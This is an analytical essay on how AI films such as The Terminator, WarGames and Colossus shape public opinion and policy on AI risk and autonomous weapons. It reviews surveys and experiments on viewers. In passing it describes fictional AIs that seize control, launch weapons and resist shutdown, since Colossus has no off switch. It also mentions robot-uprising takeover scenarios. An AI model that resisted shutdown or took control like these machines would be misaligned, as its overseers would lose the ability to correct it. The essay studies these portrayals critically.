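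According to Yudkowsky, people judge how typical the whole story sounds. Cutting support to local governments sounds like Reagan, and this makes up for the support for unwed mothers, which doesn't. He recommends adding up the implausibility instead of averaging it, with one bit for each halving of the probability. If the cuts count for one bit and the support for unwed mothers for four, they add up to five bits, a probability of 1/32, the same as for the five-step plot. Psychologists still disagree about what causes the mistake, and some attribute it to random noise in people's reasoning, but an extra event can never make a plot more probable.

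The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Operators are much more likely to try to shut down a network that has gone wrong than one that hasn't, so earlier steps in the plot help cause later ones. To account for this, you multiply the probability of the first step by the probability of each later step given that the ones before it have happened. If the first probability is 0.5 and each of the others is 0.9, the whole plot has a probability of about 33 percent, more than ten times the earlier figure. Each step considered by itself could still have a probability of 0.5.

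Dependence can also make a plot less likely. A government nervous enough to watch a network closely may be too nervous to connect it to weapons. If two steps rule each other out, the plot can't happen. So if each of five steps has a probability of one half, the probability of the whole plot can be anything from zero to one half. Anyone who quotes the 3 percent figure has to show that the steps are independent.

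The 3 percent is also only the probability of that particular plot. Some steps in the film may not be necessary in the real world, since a network without weapons could do damage some other way. If there were ten different plots, each with an independent probability of 1/32, the chance of at least one happening would be about 27 percent. You could work through *The Terminator* scene by scene, arrive at a tiny probability, and still know very little about how dangerous AI is.

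### How often film machines turn bad

Counts of films fit Bostrom's point about which stories are fun to watch. *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from the newsletter Stat Significant, trained a model to read more than 24,000 film summaries on Wikipedia, pick out the films with an AI character, and classify the character as a friend or an enemy of humanity. AI appears in nearly 15 percent of mainstream films this decade. It is a villain roughly half the time, a share that has hardly changed in seventy years. R. Z. Nicolet's informal count, from 2025, found bad outcomes in 53 percent of films centred on AI and 18 percent of the others. Both results depend on judgments about what counts as a villain or a bad outcome, made by a model in the first case, so the exact figures don't matter much.

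A film needs something to go wrong, and in a film about a machine, the obvious choice is the machine. Someone who counted films set mostly on airliners would find many bombs and hijackings, but the count would be a measure of what people like to watch, not a reason to avoid flying. Similarly, nobody makes a film about a real AI system that does its job for years without incident, and Nicolet's 53 percent measures how often writers made a story about AI end badly.

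The most useful finding in the larger count is that the share of villains stayed steady. Seventy years ago a computer filled a room, and since then computers have learned to play chess, translate and write. If the share of villains in films reflected how machines behave, we would expect it to have changed at some point. Stat Significant jokes that films give a roughly 50 percent chance that AI will seek our annihilation, which shows how easily a share of films can be turned into a probability.

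### Pynadath's jokes and Sofge's complaint

In his satire *Evil AI @ The Movies*, the AI researcher David Pynadath (2007) asks what it would take to build the films' villains. He first pretends to worry that blockbusters will give children a bad impression of his field, then admits, "I have no idea what effect these movies are having". His stated complaint is that real AI is far less evil than Hollywood's, and that the best effort so far is the Microsoft paper clip, an office assistant that many users found annoying. He then reviews the villains as though they were research projects, listing unsolved problems and a design flaw for each.

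Pynadath gives HAL 9000 a prize for the most unreasonable claim in AI research, that no computer of its type has ever made a mistake. He also asks why HAL has higher brain functions, since the ship can finish its mission after an astronaut disconnects them. The writers needed a villain with a personality, which an engineer would have left out. The series continued into 2008 with the computer in *Demon Seed* (1977), which cures leukaemia but refuses to mine the sea floor. Pynadath thinks it would have survived longer if it had done the minimum its owners asked and pursued world domination the rest of the time.

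Pynadath's piece on *Colossus: The Forbin Project* makes a more serious point, though he keeps joking. Colossus is a brilliant computer that controls the American nuclear arsenal, but he notes that it would have done equally well with the simple rule of bombing anyone who didn't give it what it wanted, because its power comes from the weapons. He also compares its fate with that of HAL, which came from a space programme and has an off switch. Colossus has none because its military designers were afraid that the Soviets would use one. The idea is worth considering for real military systems, but the film only suggests it, and someone would have to examine those systems to find out whether it is true.

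In *Robots Are Evil*, published in *Popular Science* in 2014, the journalist Erik Sofge argues that the fear of killer machines is a product of fiction. The physicist Stephen Hawking had just written in *The Independent*, a British newspaper, that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. Sofge noticed that the month's news was the release of *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher who becomes a dangerously powerful AI, and that nothing alarming had happened in robotics. He concluded that science fiction can trick even geniuses into embarrassing themselves.

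He traces the fear back to *R.U.R.*, which he reads as a political allegory with the robots standing in for the working class. So, on his view, people who worry about robot uprisings have taken a play about class far too literally. He also compares Skynet to King Arthur. Readers would think it ridiculous if an article on threats to British security mentioned that Arthur might wake up and save the country, and he doesn't see why mentioning Skynet is any better. This objection is hard to answer for anyone who offers Skynet as an example of what AI has done.

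It is a weaker reply to Hawking, because the history of a fear doesn't show whether the fear is justified. People told stories about men with wings long before anyone flew. The release of *Transcendence* explains why a newspaper printed the article that May, but not why Hawking believed it. The Singularity Institute had used *I, Robot* in the same way ten years earlier, to get attention for an argument against the film's own idea of safety. Hawking also had three co-authors, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and presumably didn't get his views on the subject from a film.

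Sofge had little evidence that films had caused the fear in general, either. Other people also assumed they had. In *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, a robotics researcher at the University of Memphis tells the colleagues he is polling that he is sure they know Hollywood feeds the public's fear of intelligent robots. Sofge does admit that you can't disprove someone else's version of the future.

He nevertheless tries to show that this version is unrealistic, with help from Daniel H. Wilson, a roboticist and the author of the novel *Robopocalypse*. Wilson told him that an AI usually has a few inputs and one narrow job, such as deciding when a car should brake. A machine that walked around and talked like HAL was "very fanciful" and more than any problem called for. This was a claim about machines rather than films, and the part about talking held for less than ten years. By 2023 millions of people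 were having conversations with language models. That doesn't make Skynet more realistic, but it shows that someone can be right to ignore a film and still be wrong about the technology.

### Refuting the film

People on the other side of the argument had grown tired of having their views linked to Skynet. Eden (2016) wrote *The Singularity Controversy* for policy makers on behalf of the Sapience Project, a London think tank. The singularity is a proposed turning point in history that many of its proponents expect by the middle of this century. Eden found that all the careful accounts of it share three ideas: some intelligence far beyond the present human level appears, progress speeds up, and life afterwards is so different that people today can't foresee it.

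Eden complained that critics often attack the plot of a film and believe they have answered the argument that a system much more capable than people could do them serious harm. In *The Matrix*, for instance, the machines farm human bodies for electricity. This is a hopeless way to generate power, but that flaw has no bearing on whether such a system could be dangerous. Most of the writers Eden had in mind also rejected the robot uprising, since they expected trouble from indifferent machines rather than hostile ones. He said that some critics went further and attributed film plots to writers who had tried to distance themselves from those plots.

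He also describes a critic who made a proper case against the singularity. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts that progress is speeding up and that something more intelligent than us may come next, and rejects only the claim that this would be a break in history. Chaisson measures the development of galaxies, living things and machines by the rate at which energy flows through each gram of them, and argues that the next step need not be more important than earlier ones. He may be wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on films, so believers in the singularity have to answer it on other grounds.

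Eden had a stake in the dispute, as an editor of a collection of essays on the singularity. He cites two press articles, from the *Guardian* and *Ars Technica*, as examples of misattribution, but he doesn't show how common the mistake is. He also grants that some science fiction has helped people understand the risks of AI, and he recommends a story himself: *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which a careless beginner loses control of his magic, is in his view a better guide than the Terminator. Yudkowsky, too, later told stories to explain the danger.

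Sofge and Eden can both be right about the films without settling their disagreement about AI, and probability theory shows why. Something is evidence for a claim if you would be more likely to see it when the claim is true than when it is false. Cameron wanted to make a frightening film, and he would have made the same one even if AI were always going to be harmless. Someone who gave AI catastrophe a 10 percent chance before seeing the film should therefore still give it 10 percent afterward.

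The same goes for a film that makes people feel safe, or one with a plot so stupid that they laugh at the whole idea. A person who puts the danger at 40 percent, and realises that most of this came from *The Terminator*, should go back to the estimate they would have made without the film, rather than to zero. They will have to look at the machines themselves to work out that estimate.

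## Film comparisons in weapons policy, from WarGames to the campaign against killer robots

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David, the presidential retreat, on its opening weekend in June 1983, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. He then had someone find out whether the film's events could really happen. In the film, a teenager looking for new computer games dials into the military computer that controls America's nuclear missiles and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer doesn't distinguish the game from a real war, so it tries to launch the missiles and win. It stops only after simulating every nuclear war it can devise and finding that nobody wins any of them.

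On 8 June, Reagan asked at a White House meeting whether anyone had seen *WarGames*. Nobody had, so he told them the plot while the defence experts tried not to smirk, according to an oral history in MEL Magazine. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought.

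The result was NSDD-145, the first presidential directive on computer security, which Physics Today dates to 17 September 1984. Most retellings come from a history of cyberwar by the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016). Kaplan says the directive's main author was Donald Latham, the Pentagon official to whom Vessey had passed Reagan's question. Latham had been an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The directive put the NSA in charge of securing the country's computers, including those of businesses and private citizens. Jack Brooks, a congressman who didn't want a spy agency in that role, got a law passed that overrode the directive.

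The danger shown in *WarGames* existed before the film was made. People inside the NSA had been warning about it for some time, according to BRG's *Nervous System*, a consultancy's article on Hollywood and computer security. Some officials knew it could be done because American spies were breaking into Soviet computers, as Uproxx points out. The screenwriters had wondered whether the military would really leave such a computer open to telephone lines, the film's least likely detail. Willis Ware, a computer security specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, assured them that it might, so that officers could work from home at weekends.

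So the film probably caused Reagan's question and some of the hurry that followed, but the knowledge behind the answer already existed. Nobody can say when the White House would have acted without *WarGames*. This also wasn't fictional evidence in the sense that Yudkowsky objected to, because Reagan asked whether the plot was possible and left the answer to people who could examine real systems. (They weren't neutral, since a former NSA analyst answered the question and then wrote a directive that gave the NSA more power.)

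WarGames is also about giving a machine control of weapons. In its opening scenes, many missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys during a drill, so the military replaces them with the computer. That decision makes the teenager's prank so dangerous. But Reagan asked only whether someone could break into America's most sensitive computers, and the resulting directive was about break-ins. The policy may have focused on hackers because the experts around him already worried about them.

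### The campaign against killer robots

The other half of *WarGames* entered international politics about thirty years later. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a flying bomb that searches for enemy radar and dives into it. Its operators choose what kind of signal it looks for but can't call it back once it has found a match. In 2012, the campaign group Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. A coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the following spring.

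Critics said the campaign was using films to frighten people. Gregory McNeal, writing in *Forbes* in 2013, accused Human Rights Watch of scare tactics and said the "killer robots" meme was central to its case. But supporters of controls also had reason to dislike the comparison, since it could make a ban sound silly. The Canadian arms-control group Project Ploughshares complains in *The 'Black Mirror' spectre and autonomous weapons* that people often bring up the Terminator to dismiss serious questions about how much control humans will keep over new weapons.

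Military people also referred to the film. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", meaning the problem of what to do about a machine that can kill and can decide for itself. The following year he told a Senate committee that he didn't think it was reasonable to let robots decide whether to take a human life. Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, wrote in a book quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, that he was struck by how much the Terminator films influenced the debate. He wondered whether people would fear these weapons at all if Cameron hadn't made them.

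Comparisons to the Terminator films can refer to Skynet or to the humanoid robot, and the difference matters. Skynet starts a war that nobody ordered, and an army that wants a better missile can fairly say that it has no plans to build Skynet. The humanoid Terminator of 1984, which kills the wrong Sarah Connors first, is much closer to what the campaign opposes, because no human checks its choice before it fires. Dismissing the Skynet comparison therefore doesn't address the concern about weapons that choose their own targets.

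Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, studied how the film references got into the dispute. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading campaigners and attended the campaign's main events. In a blog post, *Friday Nerd Blegging*, she reported that journalists and independent bloggers did most of the science-fiction framing, rather than the campaign's own organisations. Campaigners did some of it too. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, published a piece called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" in 2014, after a new version of that film came out. Campaigners also told Carpenter that they had chosen the phrase "killer robots" mainly to interest the media, and she thought it had worked.

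Among people who knew the subject, the references had a different use. Carpenter thought that joking about science fiction could ease the tension in an ugly argument by making people laugh and reminding opponents that they were all nerds who had watched the same things. This sounds right, but a diplomat and a campaigner can share a joke about the Terminator without persuading each other about a treaty.

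Carpenter also doubted that films had caused the concern. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013), she pointed out that American fiction has plenty of armed robots that behave well, and asked why people kept choosing the ones that rebel. Johnny 5, for example, is an armed military robot that refuses to kill, and someone who trusted autonomous weapons could cite it. Carpenter suspected that people cite robot uprisings because they are already uneasy about machines that kill. Her argument is plausible but incomplete, because friendly film robots may be easier to forget than murderous ones.

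### Testing the name

If McNeal's accusation is right and the words "killer robots" frighten people, then people who hear them should oppose the weapons more than people who hear a duller name. Carpenter tested this in 2013 with a survey of 1,000 Americans and described the result on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics.

Carpenter asked half of the respondents about autonomous weapons in dry military language and the other half about "lethal robots", which sound more like soldiers than equipment. She also asked about support for a ban, describing it to half of the respondents as a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons and to the others as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The wording made almost no difference to either answer. Most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40 percent of them strongly, and most supported the campaign. She concluded that the campaigners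 were passing on a fear that people already had.

With 500 people in each half and opinion divided roughly evenly, chance alone can easily produce a gap of about six percentage points. So the survey could have missed a small effect of the name, but not one large enough to create the majority against these weapons. A blog reader had suggested the name might have the opposite effect, because a comic-book name would stop people from taking the issue seriously, and the result counts equally against that.

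The test does not rule out an influence from the films themselves. Someone who reads "fully autonomous weapons" may think of the Terminator just as quickly as someone who reads "killer robots". Both halves of the sample would then be thinking about the film, and comparing them would show no difference, however much the film influenced them.

### Testing the films

Kevin Young and Carpenter tried to measure the films' influence more directly in their 2018 paper *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No*, which they summarised for the political science site Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and television series, some with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. They used the number each person had seen to measure how much science fiction that person had watched.

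Young and Carpenter randomly assigned half of the sample to answer the film questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and the other half to do the reverse. Only the first group had just been reminded of the films when giving their views, so comparing the groups tests whether thinking about films changes people's answers. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have been alike in everything else, apart from chance differences.

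Across the whole sample, neither the reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect. The result for the phrase matched Carpenter's earlier finding. These results are the "no" in the title, and the "yes" refers to people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They were more likely than others to oppose autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter call the effect among these fans strong but give no figure for it in their summary. Fans are a small part of the American population, so even a strong effect on them changes the national result very little.

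People chose for themselves whether to watch science fiction, so the link between watching it and opposing the weapons could run either way, as in cultivation research, or something else, such as an interest in technology, could lead to both. The survey asked its questions in random order, so the extra opposition among fans who had just been asked about films is better evidence that films affected their answers. But that result comes from a small group within the sample, which makes it more likely to be a fluke, and researchers would need to replicate it in another survey before relying on it much.

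Availability is a sensible explanation for the result, since a reminder brings back many more scenes for someone who has watched dozens of robot films than for someone who dimly remembers one. The result also counts a little against Yudkowsky's guess that films strongly anchor people's estimates. But Young and Carpenter tested whether a reminder changes the effect of films people had already seen, possibly decades earlier, and didn't show anyone a film.

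They also asked people to explain their views in their own words. Most gave moral or practical objections, and only a few mentioned science fiction. People don't always know where their opinions come from, and some might be embarrassed to tell a pollster that theirs came from a film. Still, if people had taken their reasons from films, you would expect more of them to describe machines that become conscious and turn on their makers.

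### What changes people's minds

Opinion on autonomous weapons does change when people learn something about what the weapons do. The political scientist Michael Horowitz repeated parts of Carpenter's survey and added an experiment. Some respondents read that autonomous weapons would be more effective than the alternatives or would protect American troops, while others read that they would be no more effective. Respondents who received no such information mostly opposed the weapons, as in Carpenter's survey, but support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that the opposition depends on context.

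The finding mattered because the Martens Clause, part of the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. Campaigners had cited opinion polls to argue that autonomous weapons violate the clause. Horowitz thought it was too early to conclude this when a few sentences about military usefulness could change people's answers.

Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). If she had given people scenarios in which the weapons went haywire or slaughtered civilians, she wrote, Horowitz would have been the first to complain. She thought unprompted answers were the best measure of public opinion. Horowitz replied that no question is free of framing. For instance, a plain poll will count a person who opposes all weapons as objecting to autonomy. He admitted that he hadn't tested a scenario in which autonomous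 weapons were worse than others, and he expected one to increase opposition. Carpenter answered that his scenarios asked people about short-term military advantage and left out their consciences.

Carpenter and Horowitz agreed about more than their exchange suggests. Both found that most Americans start out opposed, and both accepted that information can change this. Carpenter has the better argument about conscience, because a person can find a weapon useful and still think it wrong. But Horowitz's result counts against the view that the opposition is fixed, whether by films or anything else. If films had given people a firm picture of a murderous robot, we wouldn't expect a sentence about protecting troops to make them more favorable to it.

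*Algorithmic Aversion*, a later experiment, surveyed 999 American adults in June 2022 to compare three possible reasons for the opposition: that the weapons will hit the wrong people, that nobody will be responsible when they do, and that it is degrading for a machine to decide who dies. Participants read about a UN-backed military operation against Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in Nigeria. A commander had found a suspected training camp in a village and could attack it with either of two drones. A human pilot would choose the target for one, and a computer program would choose it for the other. Participants then said which drone the commander should use.

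Participants were randomly assigned to five groups. In the group told nothing about the drones' accuracy, only 7 percent chose the autonomous one. Telling another group that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents roughly doubled the odds of choosing the autonomous drone (the number who chose it divided by the number who didn't), which implies that about 13 percent would choose it. When the piloted drone was slightly more likely to make that mistake, the odds rose by another factor of about ten, which implies about 60 percent. Making the autonomous drone much safer than the piloted one did not significantly increase the odds further.

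Many participants, then, had assumed that the autonomous drone would make more mistakes. In a separate survey, 300 people put the risk of misidentifying the target at about 55 percent on average for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. People in the main experiment who preferred a pilot often said this was because a program couldn't tell civilians from fighters. That worry is reasonable, since the Patriot, a highly automated missile defence system, has mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles more than once.

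Telling people that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths made no significant difference, though most people in another survey agreed that it would be harder to hold someone accountable for an autonomous drone. To measure concern about dignity, the researchers questioned 836 of the participants again a month later. They asked, among other things, whether it would be more degrading for a prisoner to be executed by a machine that worked without a human. People who scored higher on these questions were somewhat more likely to oppose the autonomous drone, but the evidence was limited.

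These results fit badly with what people say in polls. In a 2020 Ipsos survey, about 66 percent of those who opposed autonomous weapons agreed that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line. Yet in the experiment, a small difference in civilian risk was enough to change many people's choice. People can easily agree with a moral statement on a list when nothing is at stake, but they have to decide how much the principle matters to them when one of two drones will probably kill more civilians. Roughly 40 percent still chose the human pilot in that case, so the moral objection is probably real for a large minority.

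This makes public opinion an uncertain basis for a ban, because support for the weapons could rise if they become more accurate than human-operated ones. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By 2023 they had made no substantive progress, because some states wanted the technology's benefits and others feared its harm to people. A group of government experts has since worked on elements of a possible agreement, and the treaty's members are due to consider its work at a review conference in November 2026.

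### How much the films explain

Films could still have shaped the assumption that autonomous weapons make more mistakes. *Algorithmic Aversion* mentions popular culture as a possible contributor to people's distrust, but the three explanations the researchers tested don't include it. However, film robots are usually frightening because they are so capable, so a viewer who took the Terminator as a guide might expect an autonomous weapon to be very hard to stop, but not necessarily to confuse a farmer with an insurgent. Ordinary experience of software that fails seems at least as likely a source of that assumption.

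Carpenter's 2013 survey also suggests that films were not the main source of opposition. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported that active-duty troops were the most strongly opposed, and that veterans and people with family in the military were also more opposed than the general public. *How Scared Are People of Killer Robots and Why Does It Matter*, published by openDemocracy, reported that opposition in the same survey was concentrated among highly educated and well-informed people. Soldiers may watch as many robot films as anyone, but if the fear came mainly from films, knowing more about real weapons should weaken it. In this survey, the people who probably knew most were the most opposed.

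Films, then, probably explain a small part of the opposition among Americans in general, and perhaps a larger part among devoted science-fiction fans. The main uncertainty is how much films shape opinion over many years. Every adult in these surveys grew up with robot films, or among people who had seen them, so any lasting effect would be present in every group and comparing the groups would not reveal it. Comparing countries with different robot stories might, but almost nobody has done those experiments. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, which describes a newer survey across several countries, notes that earlier experiments relied almost entirely on Americans. Many also used terrorists as the targets, which may have made people more willing to approve of the weapons than they would be in other kinds of war.

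## What studies of viewers have found

Almost every adult in the weapons surveys had grown up with robot films, which made it hard to tell how the films had affected them. Researchers who study attitudes to household robots, or to AI in general, have the same difficulty. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19 percent of people said they had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. That is a small comparison group, and people who have missed such famous films probably differ from the rest in other ways too.

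Kelley and colleagues also cite a survey by Blumberg in which 58 percent of people said they get information about AI from films, television and social media. We can't learn much about films from this figure, because it would include people who get their information only from social media.

In a 2018 Gallup survey reported by Kelley and colleagues, 76 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on their lives, which suggests that seeing the films isn't enough to turn people against it. In another survey, 82 percent wanted AI and robots to be carefully managed, but people would presumably want the same for aircraft. People express more worry when researchers ask about stories. Cave and colleagues presented eight common narratives about AI to people in Britain, and most of the narratives caused more concern than excitement. Someone can find the story of an AI takeover alarming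 and still look forward to what AI will do for them, so the results depend heavily on which of the two researchers ask about.

### Counting remembered robots

In a 2016 study of older adults, Sundar and colleagues found that those who recalled more robots from films were less anxious about robots, particularly if they recalled humanlike robots they had felt sympathy for. *Optimus Primed* (Banks, 2020) describes this study and reports a partial repeat of it.

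Likeable film robots may put people at ease. It may also be that people who enjoy technology watch more robot films, remember more of them, and feel less nervous about robots for reasons unrelated to films. *Great Expectations?* (Horstmann and Krämer, 2019) reports a survey with some evidence for part of this second explanation. People who were keener on technical devices also scored higher on a measure of experience with robots, which depended mostly on how many fictional robots they remembered.

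Horstmann and Krämer questioned 433 adults online, most of them young and well educated, and all with a European background. The survey listed 16 films and series with a total of 25 robot characters. On average, people knew seven titles and remembered nine characters. They rated the characters they remembered on a scale from negative to positive. The researchers sorted the characters using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds items people rate in similar ways.

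Viewers saw nine characters as negative, including HAL 9000, the machines from *The Matrix* and the model of Terminator that Schwarzenegger plays. They saw eight as positive, including Wall-E, R2-D2 and Johnny 5. The other military robots from *Short Circuit* were among the negative characters, although they have the same design as Johnny 5, so viewers evidently judged these robots by what they do in the story.

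Horstmann and Krämer measured fear of an uprising by asking people how far they agreed with 12 statements based on familiar science-fiction plots, such as that robots will try to free themselves from humans. The average answer was 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly on the side of disagreement. People who remembered more of the negative robots agreed more, by 0.08 points per extra robot. This link held after the researchers allowed for friendly film robots, news reports about robots, contact with real ones and attitudes to technology. But all these factors together explained less than 6 percent of the variation in answers.

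Horstmann and Krämer also measured a broader kind of unease, using statements such as "I don't know why, but humanoid robots scare me". The number of negative robots people remembered mattered even less here, making no significant difference. How much they liked technology mattered far more. This fits better with the 2016 study, in which older adults were less anxious the more film robots they could recall. A person may find a robot uprising fairly plausible in the long run and still be comfortable with a robot in the kitchen.

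The link between villains and fear of an uprising is tentative for three reasons. Horstmann and Krämer first tried to explain people's fears with a larger statistical model, but it fitted the data poorly, so they used a simpler analysis. They also asked about films before asking about fears, and the reminder could have affected the answers. Young and Carpenter could check for this effect in their weapons survey because they randomised the order. Finally, Horstmann and Krämer's survey shows only an association. Someone who already worries about robots may seek out films about uprisings, or remember the villains better.

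The same survey suggests that films may affect how capable people think robots are. People with more experience of robots thought they had more skills, and people who thought this expected to see more robots in daily life. But Horstmann and Krämer counted film characters, news reports and contact with real robots all as experience, so we can't tell how much of this comes from films. On average, people rated robots 3.6 out of 5 for machine-like abilities but only 1.6 for human-like ones, the kind Johnny 5 has.

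### Sympathy for the Terminator

Banks asked 410 American adults, a roughly representative sample of the population, about fictional robots and then showed them a video of a real one. Participants first explained in their own words what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. Then they named robot characters from memory, up to three each from print, from film or television, and from interactive media such as games, and rated how good each one was and how much sympathy they felt for it. Finally, they watched the video, in which a humanoid robot called Ray describes what it can do and asks viewers whether they think it is real. They said how much they trusted Ray, what mental abilities they thought it had, and whether they would work with it on a project.

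The number of characters people recalled was not significantly related to how they described robots or what they thought of Ray. This is only weak evidence against the 2016 result. The degrees of freedom that Banks reports, which depend on how many people a test includes, imply that these two tests used only about 49 of the 410 people. With 49 people, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so even a simple test would miss a real correlation of that size about half the time. The 2016 study also included only older adults and only film characters, so the two studies might differ even if both were right.

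People's feelings about the characters were a better guide to their opinions of Ray. Those who recalled characters they found good and sympathetic were more likely to trust Ray, to think it could have feelings, and to accept the invitation to work with it. For this test, which used nearly the whole sample, Banks combined the two ratings of the characters into one score and the opinions of Ray into another, weighting them to make the two scores agree as closely as possible. Even then, the scores shared only 7 percent of their variation.

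Banks suggests that people who feel for a character form a rule of thumb about robots in general, which they then apply to a real one. That's possible, but some people may simply warm to robots easily, and they would sympathise with both Wall-E and Ray without either feeling causing the other. The survey can't separate these explanations because people weren't randomly assigned characters to watch.

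The Terminator was one of the screen characters people named most often, and Banks lists it with Johnny 5 among those that most commonly received the highest sympathy ratings. Horstmann and Krämer, however, found it among the villains. The most likely reason is that a person who types "Terminator" into a survey may mean either the killer of 1984 or the protector in the sequel. Sympathy also isn't the same as approval, since Banks's list includes the villain Ultron from the *Avengers* films. Neither study gives separate scores for the Terminator or Johnny 5, so their results don't show how much either character affects trust or fear.

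It is hard to measure the effect of films by counting the ones people have seen. Two people can see the same Terminator films, and one may remember a machine that wouldn't stop killing while the other remembers one that learned to care about a boy. A survey that records only which films they have seen would not show this difference.

Another problem, Banks points out, is that recall measures which characters come to mind, whereas a proper test of cultivation would need to measure how much people have watched. If repeated viewing slowly shapes beliefs, as cultivation theory holds, films that someone has largely forgotten might matter as much as the few they can name.

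### Experiments on viewers and robot users

Researchers need to assign viewers at random to test whether a film changes what people think. Appel, Krause and colleagues did this in *Meaning Through Fiction* with 56 students, mostly women, whose average age was 21. Twenty-nine watched *Robot & Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), a film without robots in which journalists interview the inventor of a time machine. The two films are about the same length and had the same average IMDb rating, and the students found them equally absorbing.

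Afterwards, all the students answered questions about humanlike robots that care for elderly people. Appel and colleagues measured how clear an idea the students had of such robots, for instance whether they could name several chores the robots might do. They also measured how well the robots fitted the students' self-image and principles, and whether the students would use one for a relative or in their own old age. All three scales ran from 1 to 5, and the students answered the same questions again about two weeks later.

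The students who had seen *Robot & Frank* scored one point higher for having a clear idea of these robots, and the difference was still 0.97 points two weeks later. This is a large effect, and because the students were randomly assigned to films, it is good evidence that the film caused the difference. It is also not very surprising, since people who have just watched a robot cook and clean for an old man for an hour and a half can name some chores these robots might do.

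The film made no significant difference to students' willingness to use such a robot. Those who had seen it scored 0.16 points higher, with a standard error of 0.25, so the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about a third of a point to a rise of about two thirds. The experiment was too small to show whether the film made students more willing, less willing or neither.

Appel and colleagues draw a more positive conclusion because they found an indirect link between the film and willingness. Seeing the film raised clarity by 1.00 points. Each additional point of clarity was associated with a 0.38-point higher score for how well robots fitted the students' view of themselves, and each additional point on that scale was associated with 0.79 points more willingness. Multiplying these figures gives a rise in willingness of about 0.30 points, and the result for two weeks later is nearly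 the same.

The study randomized only the first step, so the later steps are associations, like those in the surveys. Students who came away with a clear idea of care robots, or who felt that robots fitted their principles, may have been more open to them from the start. The predicted rise of 0.30 is also larger than the 0.16 the researchers observed, so if the indirect route is real, something else about the film may have had the opposite effect. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a robot could also put some people off, which seems quite likely with robots that might wash them in old age.

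*Robot & Frank* is a friendly film, and Appel and colleagues say that a story about dangerous technology might produce more negative results. They also describe an experiment by Mara and Appel (2015), in which people who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it did. Both experiments are somewhat relevant to Paulie's robot and Johnny 5, but neither included a film in which a machine hunts people.

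A frightening film may not work the same way in reverse. Appel and colleagues discuss research showing that people pick up information from fiction, some of it false, and later use it to answer questions about the real world. Rapp and colleagues (2014) found that this happens less with fantastical stories than with stories in ordinary settings. A film robot that does housework in the near future might therefore influence viewers' beliefs more than a killer robot sent back through time, even if the killer is much easier to remember.

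People also change their minds when they meet a real machine. Horstmann and Krämer (2020), in *Expectations vs. actual behavior of a social robot*, tested this with 162 people, nearly all of them students, and Nao, a humanoid robot small enough to stand on a table. Everyone first read a description of Nao, either as a future helpful assistant or as a robot that would outdo people and take over many of their tasks. Each person then played a guessing game and swapped personal questions with Nao. An experimenter in the next room operated the robot, much as Doornick operated Sico. Nao conversed quite naturally with some people, but with others it made grammatical mistakes and kept misunderstanding them.

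This experiment randomly assigned people a description to read and a version of Nao to meet, so it does show cause and effect. People who expected a competitor found Nao less sociable. Reading a few sentences beforehand was therefore enough to affect how they saw a real robot they talked with. But the quality of the conversation had the strongest effect. Horstmann and Krämer concluded that a robot's behaviour affects people's judgements more than their expectations or background do.

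This suggests that people's expectations from films will change fairly quickly once they use a machine, at least on matters that using it can settle. People can learn in ten minutes that a robot is bad at conversation, but a guessing game won't show them whether a much more capable robot would resist being switched off. Experience should therefore correct what films have taught people about a robot's skills sooner than what they have taught about its dangers. The experiment tested only people's opinion of the robot in front of them.

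### The first picture that comes to mind

None of these measurements shows how people use films when they talk. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or engineering. They interviewed half in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected.

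Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Of the eight who said it had not influenced them, seven brought it up anyway. For many, the first image of a bad future came from *The Terminator*. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it". Another, who doesn't watch science fiction, knew about machine takeovers from other people and from jokes on the internet. If films also influence people who haven't seen them, comparing viewers with non-viewers will underestimate a film's influence.

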